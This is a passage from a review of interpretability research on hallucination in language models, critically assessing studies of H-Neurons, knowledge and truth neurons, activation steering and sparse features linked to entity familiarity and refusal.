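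Steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and a small set of outgoing connections was enough to produce nearly all of this effect. When the effect could pass through only 2,998 connections, the score was 39.4, compared with 79.7 for a random set. The incoming side involved many more connections. For the direction taken from the prompt, the smallest tested set of connected paths that met the researchers' standard of recovering 85% of the difference had 16,451 connections. A set of 3,403 recovered 82% but hardly affected behaviour in a check on eight questions. For the direction taken from the model's replies, even 14,656 connections recovered only 77%.

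These figures count links between whole attention and feed-forward components, so they don't measure how many neurons matter in each layer. They do show that an intervention can work through a fairly small route that accounts for little of the ordinary behaviour. Replacing only the reply direction with its value from the non-sycophantic run explained less than a third of the difference that the instruction made. Tripling the H-Neurons could likewise raise compliance through a route that the model rarely uses without intervention.

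The same study gives another reason to doubt a single compliance mechanism. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu needed only 699 connections for 99% recovery of the model's position along a direction for refusing harmful requests. They disrupted the two directions in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that sycophancy and refusal have rather different origins in that model.

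A model may not need dedicated units for agreeing. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy in Gemma 2 models more as a weakening of independent judgement, across a network associated with moral evaluation and the analysis of contradictions, than as stronger reasoning in favour of the user's position. Those labels are interpretations of internal activity and could be wrong. But if a model agrees because its resistance weakens, a search for "compliance neurons" could return units that have little in common except that amplifying them interferes with that resistance.

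## Switching neurons off to test factual accuracy

The compliance experiments do not show whether H-Neurons cause false answers. A more direct test is to switch neurons off and count how many factual questions the model still answers correctly. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2021, choosing the neurons in several ways. Some found large losses of accuracy, and others no measurable change.

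### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact a model knows. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To find the neurons behind an answer they used a method called integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation z_j, the score is

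score_j = z_j × ∫₀¹ P′(αz_j) dα,

where P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that neuron's activation, and P′ is its slope. In words, the method raises the activation in small steps from zero to its actual value, averages how steeply the probability responds along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation. Since only one neuron changes, the result is simply

score_j = P(z_j) − P(0).

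If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron off, the score is 0.08. The method selects neurons by the effect of switching them off, while the search for H-Neurons selects them by how their activity correlates with errors.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one and that recurred across most rewordings of the same fact. They adjusted the share of rewordings required until each fact had between two and five neurons on average. Zeroing a fact's neurons cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active cut it by 1.5%.

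Some drop was bound to happen, because the score measures the effect of zeroing. The more informative findings are that about four neurons were enough for a drop of this size, and that facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the output vectors of about four neurons per fact to insert a new answer. This answer became the model's top prediction 34% of the time, but never did when they rewrote random neurons.

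Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected that effects like these don't show where a model stores knowledge. They ran the same search on the grammatical question of whether "this" or "those" fits a given noun, and it worked just as well. One neuron stood out for plural determiners and another for singular ones. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together.

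The intervention also rarely changed the model's choice. On the grammar tests, zeroing the neurons lowered the share of correct choices by at most 5.2 percentage points. A 29% cut in probability can also leave the answer unchanged. If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.43 and the runner-up has 0.15, the model still answers Dublin. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold a lot of information, but that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model".

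Their other objection is that an edit can change how a model completes one sentence without teaching it the new fact. They used ROME, a related method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome, but when a sentence began with Ottawa, it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. A model that had really learned the new fact would have changed both completions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue more generally that the assumption behind knowledge neurons may be too rigid, and that it neglects the part attention plays in expressing a fact.

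### Truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, adapted the method to look for neurons that support true answers in general. They used the 790 misconception questions in TruthfulQA. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, labelled A and B in random order, and the model had to reply with a letter. The researchers scored each unit twice, once for its effect on the probability of the right letter and once for the wrong letter:

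D_j = score_j(right letter) − score_j(wrong letter).

If activating a neuron raises the probability of the right letter from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of the wrong one from 0.4 to 0.3, then D_j = 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. The starting point was the neuron's activation on a baseline input, which could be nonzero. Li and colleagues scored units in the attention modules as well as feed-forward neurons, so "truth neuron" is slightly broader than "neuron" elsewhere in this literature.

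The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly. To be selected, a unit had to score above some percentage of the top score on at least 40% of the questions. They chose the units using half of the questions and checked on the other half that the average D_j was above zero.

They then zeroed the selected units and measured accuracy. TriviaQA here is a two-option version with wrong answers written by GPT-4.1, and MMLU is a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. All figures are percentages:

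| Model | Units zeroed | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA with random units zeroed | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 65.9 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 55.5 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 51.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
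| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 58.5 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 61.9 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Zeroing 37 units lowered Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score by 19 points, while zeroing 37 random units caused no loss. OLMo-2-7B lost only 1.4 points with 655 units zeroed, but that comparison is nearly uninformative because the intact model scored 50.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

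The way Li and colleagues set the threshold makes the drops harder to interpret. For each model, they started at 20% of the top score and adjusted the figure until zeroing the units noticeably changed performance but the model could still follow instructions. The final values ranged from 1% in Qwen2.5-3B to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B. A drop in all six models is therefore partly a product of the tuning, and the random units were not tuned in this way. A fairer control would try several random sets of different sizes for each model and keep the most damaging one, although this seems unlikely to produce a 19-point drop from 37 units.

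All six drops are statistically significant, but the test compares ten shuffles of the answer order on the same questions, so it gives little indication of how well the result would hold on new questions.

### Lost truthfulness or trouble choosing a letter

Li and colleagues conclude that the units encode truthfulness. But to score well on this test, a model has to identify the right answer, match it to its letter and produce that letter. Damage to either of the last two steps would also lower the score.

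With the neurons switched off, four of the six models scored between 49.3% and 50.1% on TruthfulQA, which is a reason for caution. A model that could no longer tell true answers from false ones would score about 50%, but so would one that always wrote "A", because the order of the answers is random.

The selection procedure could favour units that just make one answer letter more likely. Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions, writing "A" on 80 of them, and A is correct on half of the 100. The model would be right on 40 questions where the answer is A and 10 where it is B. Li and colleagues kept only the questions a model got right, and A is correct on 80% of these 50. A unit that just makes "A" more likely would raise the probability of the right answer on 40 of them and lower it on 10, so its average D_j would be positive and it would easily meet the 40% requirement. No model in the study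 was this extreme, with the possible exception of OLMo-2-7B, but any letter preference would push the selection in the same direction. Shuffling the answers during testing doesn't reveal this problem, but reporting accuracy separately for questions where A is right and questions where B is right would reveal it.

Llama-3.1-8B's score of 43.3% is well below chance, which a letter preference can't explain. The model may have become more likely to choose popular misconceptions, which would mean that the 37 units normally suppress them. Or it may sometimes have given neither letter. If 30% of its replies were invalid and counted as wrong, and the rest were as accurate as before, it would score 0.7 × 62.2% = 43.5%. On TriviaQA, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options, so every question produced a choice, and the model stayed above chance at 62.4%. It still lost nearly 8 points,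 so invalid replies are unlikely to be the full explanation.

Neurons for truthfulness in general should also matter on the other two question sets. Li and colleagues emphasise that accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 new comparisons, but in two models the sizes of the drops are not what we would expect from a general truth mechanism. Mistral-Nemo lost 8 points on TruthfulQA and 11 on TriviaQA, but only half a point on MMLU. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA used nearly the same instruction, to reply with the index A or B, whereas MMLU used different wording and four letters. The damage in this model therefore seems to depend more on the instruction than on the need for facts. OLMo-2-7B shows the reverse, losing less than a point on TriviaQA but 23 on MMLU, where it ended close to the 25% expected from guessing. The study also reports no random-unit control for the two additional sets.

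Li and colleagues also found that the effect was fairly even across TruthfulQA's categories, such as myths and misconceptions, which they take as a sign that the units aren't tied to particular facts. That seems right, but trouble choosing answer letters would also affect the categories evenly. A free-text version of the test would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that only had trouble choosing letters could still write "Canberra".

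### Zeroing H-Neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi ran the corresponding test on H-Neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled the neurons for each of their six domains by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 held-out questions per domain. If H-Neurons cause hallucination, scaling them by 0 should make wrong answers less common.

Zeroing the neurons did not reduce hallucination within the same domain. The rate changed by +0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600 if each model answered every set. Scaling the neurons up threefold changed the rate by −0.0006. If these neurons caused hallucination, zeroing them should lower the rate and scaling them up should raise it, but both changes were tiny and in the opposite direction. Scaling random neurons had about zero effect at every factor.

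This null result is fairly precise. A change of 0.0019 with a p-value of 0.316 implies a standard error of about 0.0019, so an average effect of more than about 0.6 percentage points in either direction is unlikely. Effects in different domains could still have cancelled out. In addition, the models always output their most probable next token, and five of the six tasks require an option or a label as the answer. A small shift in probability would change such an answer only when two options were nearly tied, so the test would miss the kind of effect that Dai and colleagues measured.

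Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-Neurons are markers of hallucination, but that manipulating them, at least in such small numbers, is not enough to control it. They also warn that suppressing neurons from the wrong domain could make hallucination worse, because some of their classifiers scored below chance on other domains. Their own intervention does not support this warning, since zeroing neurons from another domain changed the hallucination rate by 0.0001.

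Cavus and colleagues did find an effect, and they present it as confirmation that H-Neurons have causal influence. They tested two models on 500 questions each, with five random seeds. The figures are the share of answers judged correct:

| Model and questions | H-Neurons | Unmodified | H-Neurons zeroed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
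| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Zeroing the H-Neurons made both models less accurate, whereas suppressing neurons that cause false answers should make them more accurate. Doubling the H-Neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, so both performed best with the neurons unchanged. Mild general damage from the interventions would produce the same pattern, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such damage because they didn't test the models' other abilities.

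The comparison with random neurons is also weaker than the paper suggests. Cavus and colleagues report p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma, using McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. But they compared the model with H-Neurons zeroed to the unmodified model. The significant results therefore indicate that zeroing the H-Neurons affected accuracy, not whether zeroing other neurons would have had the same effect.

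In Gemma, switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from switching off H-Neurons. The difference is one point, or 5 questions in 500. In MedGemma, switching off H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but switching off random neurons raised it by 1.8. The 0.9-point drop is not remarkable if an arbitrary set of seven neurons can move the score by twice as much. The paper claims that H-Neurons have an effect beyond that of random neurons, but it reports no spread for the random baseline and no test against it, so the reliability of both differences is unknown.

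The p-values may be too small. A net loss of four or five answers in 500 would barely reach p = 0.026 in a single run, even if no answer changed in the other direction, so the test probably pools the five runs. If those runs reused the same questions, their results aren't independent.

### Steering along a signal that detects errors

Stronger interventions than zeroing a few neurons might work better. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this on all 16 combinations of their four models and four medical question sets. At the layer where their probe best detected wrong answers, they changed the activations in three ways. One targeted the neurons with the highest contribution scores. Another moved the activations along their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. The third moved them along the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. The controls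 were random neurons, unrelated directions and a setting with strength zero. The researchers computed the directions from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

Intervening on the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). The interval barely includes zero, so the selected neurons may well have slightly more influence than random ones. But the influence would be very small, and changing the output does not necessarily improve it.

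Strengthening the intervention didn't improve accuracy. The log-odds of a correct answer changed by −0.0045 per unit of strength, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.020. For a model that gets half its questions right, the top of that range would be a gain of about half a percentage point per unit.

Vankadaru and colleagues also used McNemar's test, but to compare the targeted intervention with the controls on the same questions, which the Gemma study did not do. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations showed a significant difference. Some of these tests had little chance of finding one because there were so few errors. Llama-3.1-8B got only 89 of 4,992 questions wrong in one set, which leaves about 18 errors in the test portion. The null result is most convincing for combinations with far more errors, such as Meditron-7B on board-exam questions, which had about 1,500.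 The result covers only single-layer interventions and short answers.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on residual-stream activations in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using 500 TriviaQA questions. Just before the model began its answer, they pushed the activations at one layer along the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones. They tried three strengths each way, and none of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

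An exact zero is odd because any disturbance large enough to change many answers should correct a few by luck. The push may have hardly affected what the models wrote. The probes also performed poorly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best one had an AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.752 for the model's own confidence in its answer. Roy and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or they pushed in the wrong place or by the wrong amount.

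A simpler reason to expect little from this kind of intervention is that it can't supply information the model lacks. If a model doesn't know who won a prize, a general push towards truth could at most make it say that it doesn't know, and Roy and colleagues would not have counted that as a correction. Steering could correct an answer only when the model has the right information and fails to use it. The consistently wrong answers used to identify the H-Neurons probably include few such cases.

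### A case where suppression seems to help

The clearest exception is Chen and colleagues' work on invented references. They selected neurons separately for each part of a reference, then zeroed or amplified them in Qwen2.5-32B. They report that amplifying these neurons increased errors and suppressing them improved accuracy across the parts, to varying degrees, while ablating random neurons brought no improvement. One would expect this pattern if the neurons contribute to hallucination, and neither H-Neuron study found it.

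Repeating the selection on many subsamples may have helped, since it should have reduced the number of neurons picked by accident. The study's much narrower targets may also have helped. Probes for one part of a reference, such as the authors, detected errors in that part with an AUROC of at least 0.81 but were close to chance on the other parts. Neurons for wrong author names may therefore have more uniform effects than neurons for wrong answers to trivia.

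The model also had a lot of room to improve, since it got the authors right in only 13% of references when Chen and colleagues requested 15 at a time. Unlike in question answering, the model selects which papers to name when it writes a reading list. Its first two references were more accurate than later ones, which suggests that it starts with the papers it recalls most accurately. Suppressing some neurons could raise its accuracy by making it select better-known papers throughout, even if it recalled no individual paper any better. Requesting the details of a fixed list of papers would test this.

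### Why the results differ

Differences between the models can't be the main reason the results differ. Llama-3.1-8B lost 19 points in the truth-neuron study but showed no clear effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's test or in the medical study.

How the researchers chose the neurons probably matters most. Let the margin be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the main wrong one. Zeroing neuron j changes the margin by about

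−z_j (w_j · g),

where w_j is the neuron's output vector and g is the direction in the residual stream that most increases the margin. A neuron can be an excellent detector if z_j is high on wrong answers and low on right ones. To affect the answer, it also needs an output vector that lines up with g. The contribution score behind H-Neurons ignores the direction of w_j. Integrated gradients measure the effect on the answer directly, so a truth neuron has to influence the output in order to be selected at all.

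This also helps explain why the test format matters. With free-text questions, g changes with each question, pointing towards Canberra and away from Sydney for one, and towards Jon Fosse and away from Haruki Murakami for another. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so no neuron can directly favour the right name on every question, although it could have a more general influence through later layers. In a two-option test, every answer is A or B, so a few units that affect the choice of letter can change the result on hundreds of questions. Large effects are therefore easier to get with lettered options, but they are weaker evidence of what the model knows.

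The studies also measured different outcomes. Dai and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, which can fall a long way before the answer changes. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, so their results don't conflict with a null result on accuracy. A model can also hallucinate less without scoring as more accurate, depending on how a study treats refusals. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 questions right and give false answers to the other 50. If suppressing some neurons makes it decline 10 of the questions it used to get wrong and 3 that it used to get right, it makes 10 fewer false statements, but its accuracy falls from 50% to 47%. If refusals count as incorrect, as they did for Cavus and colleagues, its measured error rate rises from 50% to 53%. Hallucination in Gemma could therefore have fallen despite the 2.4-point loss in accuracy. Counting right answers,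 false answers and refusals separately would show whether it did.

The number of neurons is a less satisfying explanation. Cavus and colleagues zeroed only seven or nine H-Neurons, which may have been too few, while Li and colleagues zeroed between 35 and 655 truth neurons. But in the truth-neuron study, zeroing 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a much larger effect than zeroing 114 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the choice of neurons evidently mattered more than the number.

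Switching off a few neurons could fail to correct false answers even if those neurons contribute to them, because other neurons may have the same effect. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) report that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact. Most H-Neurons in Gemma also have close correlates that the search left out. Suppose 30 similar neurons each add 0.05 to the margin in favour of a false answer. Zeroing nine of them reduces the margin by 0.45, which changes the answer only if the false one was ahead by less than that. Zeroing all 30 would reduce it by 1.5 and might correct many more answers. Under this explanation, H-Neurons would be minor causes of hallucination, whereas they would not be causes at all if their output vectors don't line up with g.

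To choose between these accounts directly, researchers could zero the H-Neurons together with all their close correlates, and compare the result with zeroing an equally correlated group that doesn't predict errors. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing control neurons from among the correlates, but have not yet run that test. Researchers could also apply both selection methods to one model on the same free-text questions. If switching off neurons chosen by integrated gradients still lowered accuracy when the model had to write out its answers, the case for truth neurons would be much stronger.

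## Sparse features that register whether a model knows an entity

Many hallucinations start with a name the model has little information about, so some researchers have looked for units that are active while a model reads a name, before it begins to answer. They mostly study sparse features rather than neurons. Their interventions have changed behaviour much more clearly than scaling H-Neurons has, but they mainly change whether the model answers at all. It is less clear that the features influence behaviour much without intervention.

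### Scoring features on known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about each one's attributes, such as a film's director. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right, called it unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on the model, so the same song can be known to the 9B model but unknown to the 2B one.

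They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and used SAEs to split it into sparse features. Each feature received a separation score:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active).

A score of 1 means the feature is active on every known entity and no unknown one. Reversing the sign gives the score for detecting unknown entities. In an invented example, a feature active on 130 of 200 known players and 40 of 400 unknown players scores 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55.

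A feature might score well on players and fail on cities. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for every type, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. Here are two more invented features:

| Invented feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.45 |

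Feature A has the better average, but the worst-case rule selects B. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens, because such a feature must respond to many things other than names.

The score s depends only on whether a feature is active, not how strongly. Used as an on-off detector, the feature would have an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.45 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.725, which is useful but far from separating the two groups cleanly.

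The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the same two features on 800 held-out entities and got average AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature.

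Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-entity feature was therefore active more often in all three models, as expected, but in the two Gemma models it was inactive on nearly half the titles.

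One rival explanation is that the features respond to how predictable the name is. After "Michael", for example, the token "Jordan" is easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's activation and the probability the model gave the token, which they call negligible. But a feature that is active on very few tokens can hardly correlate strongly with anything. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that those tokens are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because far more than 0.6% of tokens are easy to guess, but it may be part of what the feature responds to.

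### Steering a model towards refusal

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour in the chat versions of the models, which have been trained on when to decline. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted knowledge refusals by matching common phrases. During each question, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn.

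Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question across entity types, and could make it refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. The feature had a clearly larger effect than ten random features that the researchers raised at the same layer and strength as a control. When they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Raising the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one example it led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, raising the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

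The SAEs were trained on the base models, but their features also steered the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues infer that later training reused an existing mechanism. This is weak evidence, because many directions would carry over between base and chat models anyway. The same limitation applies to the H-Neuron classifiers, which also worked on base models.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual vector. If an added vector is at right angles to the residual vector, their sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original. Later layers rescale the stream to a standard length before using it, so the information the model had already computed about the question reaches them at about 45% of its usual strength. The random features control for this dilution.

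The effect of steering can be uneven. In one published example, the unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at steering strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500, which is within the range used in the main tests, it confidently described him as a professional soccer player. By 1,200, the output had begun to break down.

### Less attention to the name

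Ferrando and colleagues also proposed that when Gemma 2 completes a sentence about an entity, early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads then carry attributes from that position to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

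Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even when the name was a known one, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. These tests used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, roughly half the length of the residual vector, so they are less extreme than the refusal tests. The researchers compared each top feature with ten random ones. This table gives the number of comparisons in which the change in attention was significantly larger in the expected direction:

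| Feature raised | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity (more attention) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity (less attention) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The failure in Gemma 2 9B may be specific to that feature, because the second-best unknown-entity feature passed 9 of the 10 comparisons.

This is fairly good evidence that the features influence attention. The evidence that these changes in attention cause refusals is weaker, because the attention tests used sentence completions while the refusal tests used questions to chat models. It is also unclear why a model that retrieves no attributes would refuse rather than guess. Steering the feature while holding the attention pattern fixed would show whether the refusals depend on attention.

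### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a related account that does explain the refusals. The researchers, at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a network of 30 million sparse features to reproduce what the model's feed-forward layers compute, and used it as a partial replacement for those layers. This let them trace which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. Because the traces describe the replacement, the researchers treated them as hypotheses about Claude and tested them by changing features in Claude itself.

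Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers gave the same model the name as plain text to continue, without the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. In the trace of the apology, a group of features that the researchers label "can't answer" pushes the model towards declining. The main inputs to this group are features active on practically any chat prompt, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the push to decline.

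When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude says basketball. On this account, the model hallucinates when the inhibition is strong enough to prevent a refusal but the model doesn't know the fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. Claude declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors.

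A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the misfire. Let the tendency to refuse be r = 1 + u − 2k, where 1 is the default, u is the activity of the unfamiliar-name features and k is the activity of the known-entity features. The model refuses when r is above zero.

| Question | u | k | r | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 0 | 1 | −1 | Answers correctly |
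| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Makes something up |

The formula does not depend on whether the model can recall a paper's title. Reducing k to 0.3 for Karpathy would raise r to 0.4 and restore the refusal.

The results of the interventions broadly matched this account. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The same change made it invent a paper for Batson. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer, and inhibiting the known features strongly enough on the Karpathy question made it refuse. But raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, although the account predicts that it would.

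The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their traces give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it could not have found the attention mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues proposed. The two accounts may well describe different parts of one process.

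### What the features do at ordinary strengths

Both groups relied on strong interventions, so Che and Li went back to the two Gemma 2 2B features and tested them at values that occur naturally. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, at the lower end of its range of strengths. Refusals rose from 33% to 79%. (They counted any reply that gave no real answer because of uncertainty, inability or a doubtful premise, which is slightly broader than a knowledge refusal.)

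Next they set the unknown-entity feature to about the 95th percentile of its natural values, at the last token of the name only. On 400 new questions, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the feature to the extreme value reached in the original steering raised refusals by 12 points, compared with 46 points from full steering. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that much of the original effect came from changing the feature at tokens after the name, where it is not necessarily responding to an entity.

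They also swapped natural values between matched questions. Each pair had one known and one unknown entity of the same type, and the effect of a swap is

share transferred = (change in refusal rate after the swap) / (natural difference in refusal rate).

The natural difference was 27.7 points, or 41 of 148 pairs. A share of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference.

| Feature | Unknown name's value copied into the known-name question | Known name's value copied into the unknown-name question |
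|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (about 5 answers) | 0.07 (about 3) |
| Known-entity | 0.05 (about 2) | 0.20 (about 8) |

None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

A further test compared common and rare names for the same entity. For example, the model finds "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" easier than the same question about "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the value of the known-entity feature. Copying the whole residual vector from the common name into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So the residual vector at the common name contains information that helps the model answer, but this feature doesn't carry it.

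Che and Li used a direction for refusing instructions to check whether the tests were too weak to find anything. Setting that direction to its natural value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects when they exist.

The effects of removing a direction are harder to interpret. Removing the same refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues also acted at every layer and token, which may be why it had a large effect while swapping a value at one token did not. However, editing every weight matrix removes whatever any component writes along the edited direction, for any purpose, so the effect is weak evidence about the entity feature specifically.

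Che and Li also tested the average difference between activations on known and unknown entities, a direction that may combine many sparse features. In Gemma, setting this direction to its known-entity value on unknown names removed 61% of the natural difference in refusals, while setting it to its unknown-entity value on known names produced only 27% of that difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first swap removed only 7% and the second produced 89%. Something about familiarity seems to influence refusals in both models, but a single sparse feature in Gemma accounts for little of that influence.

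Che and Li also cite two tests from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the directions that detect invented entities can differ from those that steer refusals. In a Qwen model, Vicentino found that steering one feature did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and that ablating several features increased hallucination.

### A model that answers by default

Claude's default refusal may not be typical of language models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B instead answers by default. The study used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, covering well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, gave 402 wrong answers and refused 147 times.

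All 147 refusals were on questions about recent events. The model refused none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Nearly every recent question mentions a year, so the refusals seem to depend much more on whether the question contains a date than on whether the model lacks the fact.

Kazei then searched an SAE with 32,768 features and found that feature 2191 was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. Pushing along its direction, at a little under half the length of the residual vector, made the replies to all 30 tested questions start with refusal wording such as "As of". But only about a third of the replies were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with the same words, without changing any activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The feature therefore seems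 to control how the reply opens, and the rest follows from ordinary text prediction.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the earlier steering results. A refusal count based on standard phrases may include replies that begin like a refusal but then give an answer.

The same search found no feature for made-up answers. The features most associated with them marked topics and ways of phrasing the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default and that a hallucination is just such an attempt without the fact, so there may be no distinct state to find. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the SAE captured only about half of the variation in these activations and came from the base model.

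By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it could not answer correctly. Gemma 2 2B fell in between. Steering Gemma along a refusal direction, with a push about a third as long as the residual vector, turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions, so steering can work in that model without extreme strengths. Kazei derived this direction from refusals, not from entity names. The three models had nearly the same overall accuracy, 30% to 32%, which suggests that whether a model refuses by default depends more on later training than on knowledge.

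### Familiar names and missing facts

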